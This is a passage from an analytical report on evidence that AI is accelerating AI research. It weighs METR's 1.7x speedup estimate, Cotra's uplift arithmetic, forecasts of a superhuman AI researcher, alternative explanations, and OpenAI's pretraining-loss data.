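The 1.7 figure is relative to the past pace of progress. An AI R&D progress multiplier is relative to the pace we would have today without AI. If the other factors remained, that pace would be about 1.18 times the old one. Dividing 1.9 by 1.18 gives a multiplier of about 1.6. The difference between 1.7 and 1.6 is small, but it grows as the share due to other factors rises.

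Entering 1.7 as the labor uplift would be a much larger error. Suppose half of progress normally comes from software and half from growth in compute, which AI doesn't affect. For total progress to go 1.7 times as fast, software progress has to go 2.4 times as fast, since the average of 2.4 and 1 is 1.7. In the Cobb-Douglas model with equal weights on labor and experiment compute, that requires a labor uplift of 2.4², or about 5.8. A labor uplift of 1.7 would make software progress only 1.3 times as fast and total progress only 1.15 times as fast.

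If labor and compute are harder to substitute for each other, the required uplift is even higher. It is about 9.5 at an elasticity of 0.71. At 0.5, no amount of labor is enough, because software progress can never more than double in speed. So METR's estimate is also evidence about the elasticity. If AI did cause a 1.7-fold acceleration, either compute is less of a bottleneck than the most pessimistic models assume, or AI helps in ways those models leave out, such as choosing better experiments.

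### Cotra's argument

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses similar reasoning to argue that Anthropic's researchers must be getting enormous help from AI. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. If AI has roughly doubled the overall pace of AI progress, she estimates that better algorithms are arriving about two to three times as fast as before. Squaring this to account for limited experiment compute gives a labor uplift of 4x to 9x.

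She then adds a correction for diminishing returns, which set in sooner when progress is faster. For example, if a company's staff and chips both triple every year, total research input normally triples too. Sustaining twice the old rate of software progress would require research input to grow ninefold a year. With chips still tripling, labor would have to grow 27-fold, but hiring would only triple it. The uplift from AI would therefore have to grow ninefold a year, doubling about every four months, to sustain that pace.

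Cotra concludes that the uplift may now need to be about 10. This means researchers doing everything ten times as fast, not the company having ten times as many researchers. Her figure is close to the average 12-fold uplift that Anthropic staff reported in October for their best internal model.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The figure of 12 comes from informal polls in which staff voted with emoji reactions, and METR treated it as very loose evidence. The figure of 10 depends on the doubled pace, METR's attribution and an assumed production function. In April, Anthropic had estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take an uplift of around 40, which would make a 12-fold uplift far too small to double it.

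If Cotra is right, further acceleration could come quickly, because each improvement in AI would raise the uplift again. She calculates that simple extrapolation would lead to superintelligence within a year. She also reads METR's report as showing that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, but in its filing to sell shares, Anthropic says only that it "may imminently meet" that threshold.

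### How the AI Futures Project used the estimate

The AI Futures Model had not predicted an acceleration this large. Even Kokotajlo's August forecast, the group's most aggressive, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November 2026. In earlier comparisons, reality had lagged behind the AI 2027 scenario, but Lifland and colleagues calculated that an acceleration of this size was five months ahead of it.

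They kept the model and its parameter ranges, but discarded every simulation that did not match METR's estimate. The remaining simulations tended to have parameters that produce fast early automation, and their later years became the new forecast. The median date for a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) in these simulations was February 2027. Typically, AI's research taste in them had reached the level of a median researcher by September 2026.

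Lifland and colleagues also tried requiring a speedup of 1.2 in May 2026, which moved the date later. A rise from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months means AI's contribution grew from 0.2 to 0.7, doubling about every 3.3 months. In most simulations that passed the first filter, it grew faster than that.

They compared these results with several simpler extrapolations:

| Method | SAR date |
|---|---|
| Simulations with a 1.7-times speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |
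| Research taste, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in software uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's figures for how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Self-reported labor uplift | Mid-2028 |

All of the forecasters now expect a SAR in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They also put the chance of AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35% to 65%. In August, Kokotajlo, who had the earliest dates, gave a 50% chance of a SAR before 2029. METR's report was the largest reason for the change.

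Filtering the simulations treats the speedup of 1.7 as certain, although METR's own range is wide. A forecaster who trusted the original model should have concluded that the true speedup was probably below 1.7. If METR's findings were five times as likely under a speedup of at least 1.7 as under a smaller one, a 4% prior probability of a speedup that large would rise only to about 17%.

The forecasters had good reason to put limited trust in the original model, since they had built it from guesses and knew how sensitive it was. But then the few surviving simulations also deserve less trust, because they come from the same formulas and might match METR's estimate for the wrong reasons. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong but could not reach strong conclusions. The simpler methods provide a partial check, but most of them use Anthropic's benchmark scores or its staff's reports,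 so they could share an error in those data.

### Other explanations for the acceleration

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024, a pseudonymous writer proposed an alternative to AI assistance as the explanation for Anthropic's recent acceleration: the company might have got the benefits of large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. OpenAI's models started improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's had a similar speedup only in late 2025. If AI assistance had caused a second acceleration on top of the first, one might expect the best models overall to be improving four times as fast as originally, but each company sped up only once, by about twofold.

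This explanation fits the timing of the break better than AI assistance does. Staff who tried Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 reported a median uplift of only 1.25. With the same equal weights, that would speed up total progress by about 6%. AI labor therefore can't explain a near-doubling that began in October.

METR's account allows for this because it attributes much of the early acceleration to other factors and most of the current acceleration to AI. But for the AECI to follow a single steeper line, the other factors would have had to fade about as fast as AI's contribution grew. That is possible, since gains from a new training method run out, but it is a convenient coincidence. METR may have seen evidence for it in the material Anthropic redacted.

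An analysis in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) avoids the coincidence by fitting the graph with both a jump in capability at Mythos Preview and a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. On this view, progress was about 1.5 times as fast as before for much of 2026 and only recently reached twice the old pace. METR had argued against a jump with no change in slope. Mowshowitz agrees in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that the unreleased models rule that out, though the public models alone could have supported it.

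Hiring might also have contributed. Two of the eleven researchers METR quoted mentioned it, and one of them called it the biggest factor. Another researcher favored a factor other than AI, which the report redacts.

A combined trend can accelerate when the leading company changes, even if no company's own growth accelerates. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives an example from combined revenue, which grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI was growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so total growth sped up as Anthropic's share increased. The AECI estimate avoids this problem by following one company, but this makes it more sensitive to changes specific to that company.

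The index could also mislead because developers design new benchmarks in response to what current models can do, and companies train models with those benchmarks in mind. dprkay suggests this might make scores tend toward straight lines regardless of the underlying progress.

Time horizons offer a rough check on the size of the acceleration. Ho and colleagues found that each unit on their capability scale multiplies the time horizon about 40-fold, so gaining 0.55 units a year doubles it about every four months. At 1.9 times that pace, it would double about every two months, and at 1.4 times, about every three. The doubling time reported from METR's new tasks in November was 3.6 months, which suggests an acceleration of less than 1.9 times. However, that trend covers public models from several companies, and the conversion comes from much weaker models, so Anthropic could have sped up more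 than this suggests.

### A measure without tasks

Pretraining loss measures progress without tasks that people have to write and grade, and a model can't saturate it by passing every test. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict text. The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to each piece of text that came next, so a lower loss is better. Perplexity is the same quantity on another scale. A model that usually gives the right continuation a probability of one half has a perplexity of about 2.

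In November 2026, OpenAI published the perplexity of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, on a fixed sample of its own code that the models had not trained on. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepted that publication would help competitors but thought shared safety measures were more urgent (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). METR's analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year afterward, 7.1 times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, the yearly fall in perplexity increased from about 2% to about 14%.

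The sevenfold figure is not a progress multiplier. To get one, a forecaster would have to estimate how much more compute OpenAI's older methods would have needed to reach each new loss. Equal reductions in loss usually take ever larger increases in compute, so the recent improvement could represent even more progress than the slopes suggest. But the forecaster would also need to know how much compute OpenAI actually used, since a much bigger training run would lower the loss even without better software.

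The acceleration also has a plausible explanation that doesn't involve help from AI. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved the problem around March 2026 and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the slow and fast periods should be averaged together. Over two years at the old rate and nine months at the new one, log-perplexity fell by about 0.06 a year, less than three times the earlier slope. gw treats this as the default explanation but is not sure it is true.

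Loss also doesn't measure improvements made after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the 22-point difference came from reinforcement learning. At 15 points a year, the full difference equals nearly a year and a half of progress that the loss record doesn't show.

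This limits how companies could use loss to control the pace of development. Pachocki proposed that each company set limits on loss and other measures, and not pass a limit until it had become better at understanding and monitoring its AI. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded with his company's own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. Companies could respond to a loss limit by doing more reinforcement learning, or by spending the waiting time on better ways to train.

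OpenAI's loss and the capability indexes also show different trends for 2026. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes a METR note from December 5 on why the loss broke from its trend while the ECI and METR's own index, the MCI, did not. METR hypothesizes that models differ in how much they gain from producing longer output. A model with a higher loss could then keep up on benchmarks by reasoning for longer, and a lower loss would not raise scores as much as expected. METR reviewed the note less thoroughly than its usual research. If the hypothesis is right, a forecaster can't convert loss into capability without knowing how well each model uses its reasoning time.
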